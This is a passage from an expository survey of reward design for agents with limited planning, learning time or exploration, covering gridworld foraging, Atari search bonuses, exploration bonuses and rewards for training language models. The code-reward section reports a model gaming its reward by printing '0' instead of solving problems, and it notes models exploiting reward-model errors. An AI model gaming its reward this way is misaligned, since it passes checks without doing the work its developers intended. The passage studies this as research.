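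The recency reward also gives the bird a kind of memory. Calculating c requires a record of when the bird last took each action, which the bird's model lacks. The later experiments that adjusted rewards during the bird's life suggest that this memory was essential. Birds with hidden food did poorly when the reward depended only on their current observation and action, even when each combination of the two had its own reward value. When the reward included recency, they improved at every planning depth, though only slightly at the shallowest. With the literal reward, birds that planned ahead did worse than birds that considered only the immediate reward.

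A designer could presumably have put the same record into the bird's model instead. Sorg doesn't do this because an agent that plans over everything it might remember has many more situations to consider, so planning takes more computation. When the record affects only the reward, the bird plans over the same few situations as before.

### A room the agent can't map

A bird can also have a model that is accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong in one place. In the Dark Room world, the worm alternates between the two right-hand corners, and a dark room covers two squares in the middle of the grid. The bird's position sensor gives the same reading on both dark squares. One move in ten sends the bird in a random direction, so even a perfect model would often mispredict the next square.

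With the literal reward, the bird keeps going into the dark room and coming out on the same side. In its records, a reading of "dark" was sometimes followed by an exit on one side and sometimes on the other, so its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the far side, nearer the worm. The exit side actually depends on which of the two squares the bird is standing on, which its model doesn't track.

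Sorg gave the bird a penalty for going where its model predicts badly. The model predicts the bird's position, the worm's position and the bird's hunger separately. For each possible result of an action, the program keeps a running error ρ, which starts at 0. After each step it calculates a new error δ. If the result occurred, δ is 1 minus the probability that the model gave it. If it didn't occur, δ is minus that probability. The program then moves the running error a tenth of the way towards the new one:

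ρ ← ρ + 0.1(δ − ρ)

The penalty is proportional to the average of ρ² over the three predictions.

The errors are signed so that the penalty can distinguish a wrong model from bad luck. Suppose a move succeeds nine times in ten and the model correctly gives success a probability of 0.9. The error is then +0.1 nine times in ten and −0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero. The running error ρ stays close to zero, and its square averages about 0.005. Suppose instead that the model gives the near side of the dark room a probability of 0.5, and the bird comes out there ten times in a row. The errors are all +0.5, so they don't cancel, and ρ rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.33, with a square of about 0.11. If the other two predictions are correct, the average of the squares is about 0.035 in the dark room and 0.0016 for the unreliable move, a ratio of more than twenty to one.

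In the best reward Sorg found, the weight on model error was −0.963 and the weight on eating was 0.267. In the example, a step in the dark would reduce the bird's reward by about 0.034, while eating worms added an average of only 0.267 × 0.0895 ≈ 0.024 per step. Avoiding one step in the dark therefore justified at least one extra step of walking, and the bird took the longer route.

The reward also had a small weight, 0.047, on actions the bird had seldom tried. A new bird has a poor model of everything, and without this encouragement it might avoid places it needs to learn about. This part of the reward shrinks as the bird gains experience, but the penalty for the dark room remains.

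Sorg thinks an unlimited agent would probably remember where it entered the room and walk through instead of taking the detour, though he didn't build such an agent. The comparison figure of 0.0903 comes from the best agent that avoids the room, so it is a lower limit on what an unlimited agent could achieve. The agent with the designed reward achieves 99 per cent of that figure, but it may achieve a smaller percentage of the unlimited agent's score.

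### A fan that blows the wrong way

Windy World removes the dark room and puts a giant fan in the bottom middle square. The worm is in one of two places. When the bird stands on the fan's square, its move fails 95 per cent of the time and the fan blows it away from the worm. In the bird's model, its next position doesn't depend on where the worm is, so the model mixes cases in which the fan blew one way with cases in which it blew the other. The bird therefore concludes that the fan will sometimes carry it towards the worm. With the literal reward, it keeps trying to get past the fan.

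With the model-error penalty, the bird again takes the long way round, and it eats a worm about every 12 steps instead of every 30. Here the detour is also the faster route, so the reward leads the limited bird to do what a better-informed bird would do anyway. In the Dark Room, the reward leads the bird to a second-best route that it can follow reliably. The penalty doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it measures how badly the bird predicts a place, not whether a better predictor would want to go there.

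Sorg and colleagues also swapped the rewards tuned for the two worlds, and each still worked well in the other.

### How a reward can cancel a wrong map

The model-error penalty keeps the agent away from places where its model is wrong. A reward can also correct the plans that a wrong model produces, and Sorg and colleagues prove that in principle it can do so however wrong the model is. Suppose the designer wants the agent to give action a in situation o the score C(o, a), and to choose actions by these scores. An agent with unlimited look-ahead adds the immediate reward to what it expects to earn afterwards, so the designer subtracts that expectation in advance:

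R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ × (the best next score that the agent's model predicts, on average)

For example, suppose a designer wants a bird with γ = 0.95 to turn left because a wall blocks the way up. She wants the bird to give left a score of 1 and up a score of 0. The bird's map doesn't show the wall, so the bird predicts that going up leads to a square where the best action scores 5. It will add 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 to the reward for going up, so the designer sets that reward to 0 − 4.75 = −4.75. If going left leads to a square where the best action scores 2, she sets the reward for going left to 1 − 0.95 × 2 = −0.9. The bird then gives left a score of 1 and up a score of 0, so it turns left.

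But to write such a reward, the designer needs the right score for every action in every situation, and if she knew all of these she would have little need for a planner. The researchers tested whether the bird could find such a reward through experience. They gave it a fixed map that left out the walls between the corridors, and adjusted the 324 numbers as before. Birds at every planning depth they plotted eventually reached the best possible score, but took more than ten times as long as birds with a correct map. The deeper a bird planned, the more slowly it learned. The bird that looked only one step ahead, and so never used the map, learned fastest.

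Deeper planning can do harm partly because errors accumulate in the predictions of the agent's *world model*, the learned simulator it uses for planning. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that a small error in predicting one step can produce an error in the predicted return that grows with the square of the planning horizon. For example, if the imagined state drifts a further small amount e from the real one at every step, and the predicted reward is off by as much as the state is, the errors add up to 0 + e + 2e + … + 9e = 45e after 10 steps and 190e after 20, roughly four times as much.

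So a designer with a shallow planner has to know whether the agent's model is accurate before making it plan more deeply. Deeper planning substitutes for a better reward when the model is accurate, but it may make the agent perform worse when the model is poor, as it did when the food was hidden.

### A test on Atari games

The foraging worlds are very small, and Sorg and colleagues built each one to expose a particular limit, so a designed reward was likely to help there if it could help anywhere. The results show that a reward can compensate for these limits, but not how often it will in a task that wasn't built to expose them.

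Acrobot, a standard test problem, was the first environment the same researchers used that they had not built themselves. They gave a planning agent a perfect model of the arm. With the literal reward, looking 7 steps ahead was no better than looking 1 step ahead, because the goal was too far away for both. Adjusting the reward during the agent's life improved both agents, and the one that looked further ahead did best.

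Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, ran a much larger test on 25 Atari video games. Their agent chose each move by simulating 100 possible continuations of the game, each 100 frames long, and averaging the rewards it collected in them. It devoted more simulations to the moves that looked better so far. This method, called UCT, has two separate sources of error, because it looks only a limited distance ahead and tries only a sample of the possible continuations. The agent used the game program to simulate the future, so its model had no errors.

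The researchers added a bonus to the reward that the agent used in its simulations. A neural network calculated the bonus for each action from the last four screens. They trained the network to raise the agent's score in the actual game, using the same method that adjusted the bird's reward. Training lasted at most 5,000 games or a million steps. They then fixed the bonus and had the agent play 20 more games.

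The bonus significantly improved the average score in 18 of the 25 games, and in four of them it multiplied the score by more than ten. But calculating it raised the time per decision from about 200 to 300 milliseconds, and the agent could have spent that time searching. Guo and colleagues therefore also tested two agents without the bonus, one that looked twice as far ahead and one that tried twice as many continuations. Both took slightly longer per decision than the agent with the bonus. Some of the average scores were:

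| Game | Original search | Better of deeper and wider search | Original search with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*Bert | 2,706 | 6,444 | 47,599 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,928 | 6,259 | 10,312 |
| Breakout | 48 | 516 | 746 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 99,728 | 60,353 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 2,154 | 1,824 |

In 15 of the 18 improved games, the bonus beat both of the larger searches. This is better evidence than the foraging experiments give, because it compares the new reward with another use of the same computing time. Leaving out the larger searches can make the comparison misleading. In Breakout, the bonus raises the score more than fifteenfold, but a deeper search without any bonus achieves most of that gain. In Asterix, the deeper search is clearly better.

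In Q*Bert, a character hops around a pyramid and can fall off the edge. The fall takes so long that the agent may not see the loss of a life within its 100 frames. The learned bonus was negative for the move that led over the edge and positive for the others. In Ms. Pacman, the bonus discouraged the agent from continuing towards an enemy. In both games, the bonus signalled a distant consequence early enough for the agent to take it into account, as the bonuses in the corridor did.

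The comparison counts the time per decision but not the thousands of training games. The network learned from those games, while the larger searches started afresh with every decision, so some of the gain comes from letting the agent use past experience. Guo and colleagues also chose the learning rate by how well it worked on Q*Bert and Ms. Pacman, which might inflate the results in those two games. They tested the bonus at only one planning depth, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain rises and falls with depth in Atari games as it does in the foraging world.

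They left out games such as Pong and Boxing, in which the original search already gets the highest possible score.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

The penalty for model error has close relatives in current work on agents that plan or train inside a world model. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called MOPO that trains several models to make the same predictions. MOPO reduces the reward for an imagined step in proportion to the models' uncertainty about it, which discourages the agent from relying on actions whose results it can't predict. In symbols, the agent maximises

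r − λu

where r is the original reward, u is the uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

*WOMBET* (2026) uses the same formula for planning, on the grounds that the penalised return is a lower bound on the true return if the penalty is at least as large as the model's possible error. Suppose a robot's model predicts a return of 10 for a shortcut and 8 for a detour, with a total uncertainty of 3 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the detour. With λ = 1, the penalised returns are 7 and 7.5, so the robot takes the detour. If the penalties cover the possible errors, the detour will return at least 7.5 on average, while the shortcut might return only 7. With λ = 0.5, the penalised returns are 8.5 and 7.75, so the robot takes the shortcut.

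The choice of λ therefore matters. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested several values on a simulated four-legged robot. Without a penalty, the robot's controller collected more reward in its imagined world but visited more states where its model's predictions were uncertain. A stronger penalty brought the imagined results closer to those in the simulator that stood in for reality, but it also lowered the imagined reward for the task. If the designer makes λ too large, the robot will predict its results accurately but accomplish little.

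The penalty can also make an existing error worse. *Puzzle it Out* (2026), which deals with several agents learning from recorded data, points out that if a model already underestimates the reward, subtracting a penalty lowers the estimate further. Its method instead leaves the reward unchanged and trains less often on the imagined steps that the model is unsure about.

A more basic objection to penalising uncertainty is that it may be high in the wrong places. According to *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), nothing guarantees that a robot's model will be uncertain where the robot is about to hit something. In the paper's example, uncertainty is high in open space, while signals based on the robot's distance sensors respond near the walls. A penalty on uncertainty would then push the robot out of the open space where it is safe. The paper favours penalties based on things the robot can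 measure, such as distances and contacts.

The Dark Room is a hard case for MOPO's kind of penalty too. Several models trained on the bird's records would all treat the two dark squares as one, and with enough data they would agree that the bird comes out on each side half the time. A penalty that measured uncertainty by the models' disagreement would therefore be close to zero. Sorg's penalty works there because it compares predictions with what happens next. But the bird has to enter the room and be wrong a number of times before the penalty builds up. Those mistakes are harmless in a grid with worms, but similar mistakes on a staircase may cause harm.

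Even whether the term should be a bonus or a penalty depends on what the agent lacks. The survey also describes Plan2Explore, which rewards an agent for visiting states where its models disagree, so that it learns about those states. This makes sense if the models disagree because the agent hasn't been there yet, and if it has time to visit. If it must act on the data it already has, it does better to avoid those states. If its model could never represent a state correctly, as with the dark room, more visits won't help.

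## Limits on learning time and exploration

The foraging birds lived for 200,000 steps, which gave them time to learn whatever their models could represent. An agent with a shorter life can't learn everything, so its designer has to decide what it should try to learn and can use the reward to encourage the agent to learn it.

### Learning by trial and error

Q-learning is a standard method for agents that have no model of the world. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each situation s. Each estimate is the discounted return the agent expects if it takes that action and then behaves as well as it can. After every step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

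Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here R is the reward the agent received, s′ is the new situation, max picks the highest estimate among the actions available in s′, and α is the learning rate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one so that it keeps exploring.

The estimates in this table are slow to reflect a distant reward. Suppose a reward of 1 lies at the end of a ten-step path, α is 0.1, γ is 0.99 and all the estimates start at zero. The first time the agent collects the reward, only the estimate for the tenth step changes, from 0 to 0.1. On the next trip, the estimate for the ninth step rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01. The estimate for the first step doesn't change until the tenth trip.

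### Worms now or fish later

The agent in the worms-and-fish simulation, which Sorg calls Fish-or-Bait, learns by Q-learning. The simulation takes place on a six-by-six grid with barriers, where one corner has an endless supply of worms and another has an endless supply of fish. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a worm, or eat. To catch a fish, it must carry a worm to the pond without eating it on the way. Eating a fish is worth 1 to the designer, eating a worm is worth 0.04, and any other step is worth 0.

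The agent's reward consisted of three numbers between −1 and 1: one for having just eaten a fish, one for having just eaten a worm and one for neither. Sorg searched for the best three numbers for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments of 1,000.

| Lifetime in steps | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish | What the agent lives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | Zero | Worms |
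| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Worms |
| 26,000 to 50,000 | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fish |

The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, so in shorter lives the reward for fish hardly matters. In lives between that length and 26,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but wouldn't have enough time left to make up for the steps spent learning, so the best reward keeps it away from the pond. From 26,000 steps, learning to fish is worthwhile, and the best reward penalises eating worms, because an agent rewarded for eating them is likely to eat its bait.

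With the best version of the literal reward, the agent doesn't switch to fish until its lifetime reaches about 40,000 steps. The designed reward does better than the literal one at every lifetime, but only slightly up to 25,000 steps. The lead then grows quickly, and from 40,000 steps on it stays at about 450 points. Reversing the designer's ranking in the middle range therefore adds little. Most of the gain comes from longer lifetimes, where the designed reward ranks fish above worms, as the designer does, but by a larger margin.

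A rough calculation suggests that the designed reward helps mainly by saving learning time. A worm-eater earns about 0.04 per step almost from the start. A fisher that starts earning after 12,000 steps and catches up at 26,000 must earn about 0.04 × 26,000 / 14,000 ≈ 0.074 per step, or one fish every 13 or 14 steps. At that rate, the 450 points are worth about 6,000 steps of fishing, which suggests that the agent with the literal reward needs about 18,000 steps to learn to fish instead of 12,000. It would then break even with a worm-eater when 0.074 × (T − 18,000) = 0.04 × T, at a lifetime T of about 39,000 steps, close to the 40,000 that Sorg observed.

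The switching point also depends on ε, the probability that the agent acts at random on a given step. Suppose the walk to the pond takes 10 steps. One of the six actions is eating, so with ε = 0.1 the agent has about a 15 per cent chance of eating its worm by accident on the way. With ε = 0.5 the chance is about 58 per cent. Sorg found that the higher ε is, the longer the agent's lifetime must be before the best reward switches to fish.

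### Why rescaling doesn't explain the gain

In this comparison, Sorg added a constant c to every literal reward, choosing the best c separately for each lifetime. The agent received 1 + c for a fish, 0.04 + c for a worm and c for neither. If the designed reward had done better only because it gave the agent's estimates a better starting point, the literal reward with the best c would have done equally well.

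Sorg didn't search over multiples of the reward, but doing so would have made no difference. When all the estimates start at zero, doubling every reward doubles every estimate, so the agent makes the same choices. If the reward depends only on what the agent has just eaten, shifts and multiples of the literal reward are the only rewards that keep the designer's ranking, because the designer is indifferent between 25 worms and one fish and the reward must rank them equally too. Sorg notes that his search wasn't exhaustive, because a reward that also depended on something else, such as the agent's location, might keep the ranking.

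The designed reward can make eating a worm worse than walking, but adding a constant c to every reward can't, because it shifts them all equally. At lifetimes of about 40,000 steps, the best c makes the reward for a worm slightly negative, which discourages the agent from settling down at the worms. But the reward for a worm is still 0.04 higher than the reward for an ordinary step, as it is for any c.

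### Rewarding height in a control task

The Acrobot arm has a motor only at its middle joint, and the task is to swing its tip over a line one arm's length above the point it hangs from. In the experiment that varied the resolution of the arm's angles and speeds, Sorg and colleagues used a Q-learning agent and counted all the steps it took, from the start of learning, to succeed 50 times. The literal reward is −1 per step, which doesn't indicate whether the agent is getting closer to the goal.

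The agent's reward could depend on the height h of the tip, which runs from −1 to 1, with the line at 0.5. The best reward found was about −0.1 + h at every resolution. It helped at all but the coarsest resolution, which divided each angle and speed into only two intervals. Starting from many of these resolutions, a designer would gain more by changing the reward than by changing the resolution.

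But the reward −0.1 + h is positive whenever the tip is above 0.1, and the episode ends only when the tip passes 0.5. An agent that could keep the tip between these heights would collect reward forever without finishing. The learner in the experiment could not do this, and height was a good guide for it. Like the queen bonus in chess, this reward may suit a mediocre agent better than an excellent one.

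### Exploration as an expensive calculation

An agent with limited time also has to decide how much of it to spend finding things out. In principle it can calculate this. Suppose a blue slot machine always pays 0.5. A red one pays either 1 every time or nothing every time, and the agent believes there is a 40 per cent chance that it is the good kind. With 10 plays left, staying with blue earns 5. Trying red once, and then using whichever machine is better, earns on average

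0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (9 × 0.5) = 6.7

so the agent should try red. An agent that reasons like this about everything it might learn is *Bayes-optimal*. It starts with a *prior*, a probability for each world it might be in, updates those probabilities after every observation, and takes future updates into account when it plans.

The calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. A red machine can be untested, known to be good or known to be bad, so 20 of them allow 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, states of knowledge. If the world is partly random, the number can be infinite.

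An agent that needs much less computation averages all the possible worlds into one and plans as if that average were the truth. It still updates its beliefs after each step, but it doesn't plan to learn. In the average world the red machine gives an average reward of 0.4 on every play, so this agent plays blue forever. Sorg treats this as another planning limit that a reward can mitigate. If the designer adds a bonus of more than 0.1 for playing the untested machine, the agent tries it, as the Bayes-optimal agent would.

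The bonus doesn't reproduce the full calculation. With one play left, a Bayes-optimal agent chooses blue because it will have no chance to use what it learns, but an agent with a bonus of 0.12 still chooses red.

### Bonuses that count visits

J. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proposed in 2009 that the bonus should depend on n, the number of times the agent has already tried the action in that situation:

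bonus = β / (n + 1)

The weak encouragement that made the birds in the Dark Room try new actions was a bonus of this kind. Kolter and Ng proved that, with high probability, an agent that plans in the average world with this bonus acts almost Bayes-optimally on all but a limited number of steps. Their proof assumes that the agent knows the rewards and that trying one action teaches it nothing about any other.

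*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, compares this bonus with an older one by Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman that shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. The slower rate matters if the designer wants the agent to find the best behaviour. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. After 100 tries, its average reward will typically be off by about 0.05. With β = 1, the 1/√n bonus is still 0.1, enough to make the agent retry the action after bad luck. The 1/n bonus has fallen to 0.01, so the agent may never try the action again. Kolter and Ng proved that with any bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n, an agent can fall short of the optimum for an unlimited number of steps.

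A Bayes-optimal agent can also give up on a good action, because the agent may lose more reward by testing the action than it would gain from learning that the action is good. Kolter and Ng's faster bonus therefore meets the Bayesian standard, though not the stricter one. A designer who wants good results within the agent's lifetime will probably prefer the Bayesian standard.

The proofs require very large bonuses. According to the survey, Kolter and Ng's theorem sets β at 2H², where H is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With H = 10, the bonus starts at 200 and takes about 2,000 tries to fall to 0.1. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) presents BOLT, a method that biases the agent's belief updates in favour of good outcomes instead of changing the reward. BOLT has tighter guarantees than Kolter and Ng's bonus, and it seemed less sensitive to tuning in the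 paper's experiments. So even where a different reward makes up for a limit on planning, it may not be the best remedy.

### A bonus for what the agent doesn't know

Counting visits ignores what the agent knew beforehand. After one play of the red machine, there is nothing left to learn about it, but the 1/n bonus only falls by half. Sorg's bonus, which *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) also presents, depends instead on how uncertain the agent's beliefs are:

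bonus = β_R × σ_R + β_T × √(Σ σ_T²)

σ_R is the standard deviation of the agent's beliefs about the average reward for the action. Each σ_T is the standard deviation of its beliefs about the probability of one possible next state, and the sum runs over all of them. For the untested red machine, σ_R is √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49. With β_R = 0.25 the bonus is 0.12, which is enough to make the agent try it. After one play, σ_R is zero and the bonus disappears. A coin that the agent knows to be fair gets no bonus at all, however unpredictable each toss is.

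Sorg proved a guarantee for this bonus that applies to many kinds of prior. The proof starts from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity lies many standard deviations from its mean. If the bonus is a large enough multiple of the standard deviations, it probably exceeds any error in the average world. Any error the agent then makes in valuing an option is an overestimate, so it doesn't overlook a good one. Each time it tries an overrated option, it learns something and the bonus shrinks.

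His theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a true world drawn at random from the agent's prior. It also assumes that experience with one action never makes another harder to learn about. Then, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the agent's policy comes within 4ε of the best achievable discounted return from its current situation on all but about

(Σ C(s, a) / (ε(1 − γ)²)) × ln(1/δ) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))

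steps, up to a constant factor. C(s, a) is the number of times the agent must try action a in situation s before the bonus becomes negligible.

The size of C depends heavily on the prior. If the agent knows the world is deterministic, one try is enough. If it knows nothing about how actions resemble each other, the bound on C is very large. For five situations, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, Sorg's formulas give about 65 trillion tries of each action in each situation, and a weight β_T of about 2,000. He says the best weights in practice tend to be much smaller than those in the theorems. The theorem is therefore more useful for justifying a bonus based on uncertainty than for setting the bonus's size.

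Its standard of success is also incomplete because it measures performance only from the agent's current situation onward. An agent that has fallen into a pit it can't leave therefore counts as behaving optimally from then on.

### Two tests of the bonuses

Sorg tested the bonuses in two environments and tuned the weight of each one separately. In Chain, one action moves the agent along a row of five states and pays only at the far end. The other returns it to the start for a fifth of that payoff. One time in five, the agent's action has the effect of the other one. The best policy is to keep moving forward, which earns about 3,677 in 1,000 steps. (Sorg gives the payoffs as 1 and 0.2, but these totals imply payoffs of 10 and 2.)

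The other environment, Hunt the Wumpus, is a four-by-four cave with a monster and some pits, all in unknown places. The agent smells the monster from neighbouring squares and feels a breeze next to a pit. It has one arrow. Killing the monster gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives -0.01. The episode ends if the agent misses, falls into a pit or runs into the monster. The agent knows the rules and the chance of a pit in each square, but every episode has a new cave, so dying in one doesn't show it where the dangers are in the next.

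| Method | Chain, when the agent's prior treats every action separately | Wumpus, average per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Average world, no bonus | 3,078 | 0.266 |
| 1/n bonus | 3,430 | 0.293 |
| 1/√n bonus | 3,462 | 0.291 |
| Variance-based bonus | 3,465 | 0.508 |
| BOSS | 3,003 | 0.183 |

BOSS is an alternative method that doesn't use a reward bonus. It samples several possible worlds from the agent's beliefs and lets the agent plan as if it could choose between them at every step.

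In Chain, the three bonuses' scores are too close to separate, given standard errors of 20 to 50. The theory predicts this for an unstructured prior, under which Sorg's bonus also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. When Sorg gave the agents more informative priors, nearly all the methods scored between about 3,640 and 3,660, so the task was then too easy to distinguish them.

In the Wumpus world, the methods do perform differently. The BOSS agent turns and fires at once, because the monster is in the line of fire in one of its sampled worlds. An arrow from the corner crosses 3 of the 15 squares where the monster might be, which gives a 20 per cent chance of success and explains the score of about 0.18. The agents that count visits treat turning around on a safe square as no less novel than stepping into a new one, so they spend most of their time turning in circles when the bonus has a large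 weight. The variance-based bonus rewards only actions that could teach the agent something, and it worked well over a wide range of weights, although its agent occasionally wasted time looking for more pits after it had worked out where the monster was.

All these bonuses fade as the agent learns, so the agent ends up maximising roughly what its designer wants. Fading bonuses suit an agent whose only problem is that it starts out ignorant. The bird that couldn't see its worm needed a bonus that never faded, because after eating each worm it didn't know where the next one was.

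### Rewards as teachers of language models

Language models learn from rewards in a similar way. During training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program or another model scores them. The training then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. A popular method called GRPO, which Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe, replaces each answer's score r with

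(r − μ) / (σ + δ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group and δ is a tiny constant. If all the answers get the same score, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Suppose a model solves a programming problem once in a thousand attempts and writes eight attempts at a time. More than 99 per cent of its groups will contain only failures, so a reward for correct programs alone will almost never teach it anything.

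An agent also has trouble learning from rewards that are nearly equal. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied training with a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues show that accuracy isn't enough, because the reward model must also give clearly different scores to the answers the language model is likely to write. They measure this difference by the variance of the rewards over the language model's own answers.

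Imagine that a model can give a correct answer, a wrong answer or gibberish, and that two markers score it on the same scale:

| Answer | What the designer thinks it is worth | Lenient marker | Strict marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.98 | −1 |
| Gibberish | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The lenient marker ranks all three pairs correctly. The strict marker gets one of them backwards, because it prefers gibberish to a wrong answer.

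Suppose a fairly good model answers correctly 10 per cent of the time, wrongly 90 per cent of the time and almost never writes gibberish. In the simplest form of this training, the push from wrong answers towards correct ones is 0.1 × 0.9 times the difference between their scores. The push is 0.0018 with the lenient marker, 0.09 with the designer's own values and 0.18 with the strict marker. For the same improvement, training therefore takes 100 times as many small updates with the lenient marker as with the strict one, and twice as many with the designer's own values. The strict marker's mistake does almost no harm here, because this model almost never writes gibberish.

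The lenient marker is better instead for a beginner that writes wrong answers and gibberish about equally often and is hardly ever correct. It quickly teaches the beginner to stop writing gibberish, whereas the strict marker at first pushes it towards gibberish. So neither marker is better in general.

Dividing by σ, as GRPO does, would remove the hundredfold difference in this simplified example. But it also magnifies any noise in the scores, and it doesn't help when the scores are exactly equal.

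Razin and colleagues prove general versions of these points. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so training with a thousandth of the reward variance takes at least ten times as long, other things being equal. Training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward, and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one that gives the right answer a high score. They also construct pairs of rewards in which each reward trains one group of models quickly and the other group arbitrarily slowly. The proofs for these comparisons use a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

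They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using several different rewards. Another reward model stood in for the designer's true preferences, so they could measure progress exactly, but no people judged the answers. The language model improved more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward that had artificially low variance than with less accurate rewards. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for variance alone and 0.94 for the average of variance and accuracy. These correlations are based on only a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers had built to make learning slow.

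In the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true preferences. This is an instance of the optimal reward problem with a limited training budget. With longer training, the advantage could disappear or reverse as the trained model learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

High reward variance didn't guarantee good results either. In tests with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance was also inaccurate, and its large gains in reward didn't lead to larger gains in true quality. Which of the four worked best depended on the language model.

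Accuracy matters more when nothing has to be learned. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward is always best when a model writes many answers and a program returns the one with the highest reward. The lenient marker would be an excellent judge here, because the program only compares rewards, and 1 is higher than 0.98.

### Partial credit for programs

Partial credit can separate answers that would otherwise all fail. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a reward for passing every test of a program with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. In its main experiment, which trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO, partial credit gave a clear advantage early in training. By the end, it slightly raised the chance that a single attempt was correct but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts was.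 The model solved almost the same problems under both rewards, with only 97 differing. So partial credit saved time but didn't extend what the model could eventually do, and a designer with a large training budget would have little reason to use it.

Counting tests also treats them all as equally informative. If eight of ten tests check trivial inputs, a program that handles only those inputs scores 0.8. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that such counts misdirect training, and it gives each test its own weight to account for differences in difficulty.

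*SecureCodeRL* (2026) gave partial credit in stages, for valid syntax, running without an error and producing output, and full credit only for passing the tests. Each model in the comparison was tested on 20 prompts. Only the model trained with staged credit passed any tests, and it did so on just one prompt, so this is very weak evidence that staged credit helps.

A similar reward clearly hurt performance in *Agnostics* (2025), which trained a four-billion-parameter model to write Lua programs. The model received a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. It scored lower than the comparison model on two sets of problems. During training, it often wrote a program that just printed something like "0", regardless of the problem.

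A weak model can earn more by printing "0" than by trying to solve the problem. Suppose an honest attempt is correct 5 per cent of the time, runs but gives the wrong answer 50 per cent of the time and crashes otherwise. It earns 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15 on average, while printing "0" always earns 0.2. A model that solved most of the problems would earn less by printing "0". This bonus therefore misleads weak models, unlike the queen bonus, which is a danger for strong chess programs. It also differs from the pass-rate reward, because a program can run without errors even if its author has never read the problem, while passing a good share of the tests usually takes some relevant work.

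### Penalties for invalid output

Designers also reward language models for using the right format, or penalise them for getting it wrong. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested such a penalty on models that turn written descriptions of business procedures into diagrams. When an output was too malformed for any program to read, the researchers gave it either a negative reward or zero. They also varied how much weight the reward put on the diagram's syntax, its readability and its faithfulness to the description. Combined with two language models, two starting points and two ways of generating text, these choices made 48 configurations.

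The penalty had a considerable effect on one model, Qwen 2.5, and no measurable effect on the other, Llama 3.1. It discouraged Qwen from producing unreadable output and made it less likely to settle on a single template for every diagram.

The formula for GRPO suggests one possible reason, since related methods compare the answers within a group in much the same way. Take four diagrams with scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and, for the unreadable one, 0. The standard deviation is 0.31, so the best diagram's normalized score is 0.64 above that of the worst readable one. If the unreadable diagram scores −1 instead, the standard deviation rises to 0.74 and that gap shrinks to 0.27. The penalty therefore weakens the pressure towards the highest-scoring readable diagram. The change would have little effect on a model that seldom produced unreadable diagrams. Rombach and colleagues advise designers to match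 the penalty to how often the untrained model produces valid output, though they don't offer this calculation.

Putting extra weight on one aspect of quality failed to improve that aspect and sometimes made the model produce the same poor kind of diagram repeatedly. Equal weights did better throughout. The researchers conclude that designers have to test such choices on the model they intend to train, which fits with what Razin and colleagues found for reward models.

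### Rewards that follow the learner

If the best reward depends on what the learner can already do, it should change as the learner improves. The beginner in the marking example would do best with the lenient marker until it stopped writing gibberish, and with the strict one after that. Devidze (2024) develops this idea for small simulated tasks in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In one task, an agent on a line has to pick up a key before it goes to the goal.

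A learner that always walks past the key needs a reward for picking it up. Once it picks up the key every time, that reward is the same on every attempt, so the learner can't learn anything more from it. It now needs a reward for heading towards the goal. In Devidze's adaptive method, a teacher repeatedly chooses the most informative reward for the learner's current policy, while keeping the reward simple enough for people to interpret. He tested the method with single learners and with groups of learners that started from different policies.

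The teacher in this method must already know the best policy and the return from every action, and a designer with this knowledge could often program the behaviour directly. Devidze's method for agents without a teacher doesn't require this knowledge. The agent adjusts its own reward as it learns, guided by the task's original reward, and adds a bonus for exploration.

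## Reward changes that keep the best policy, and when they are not enough

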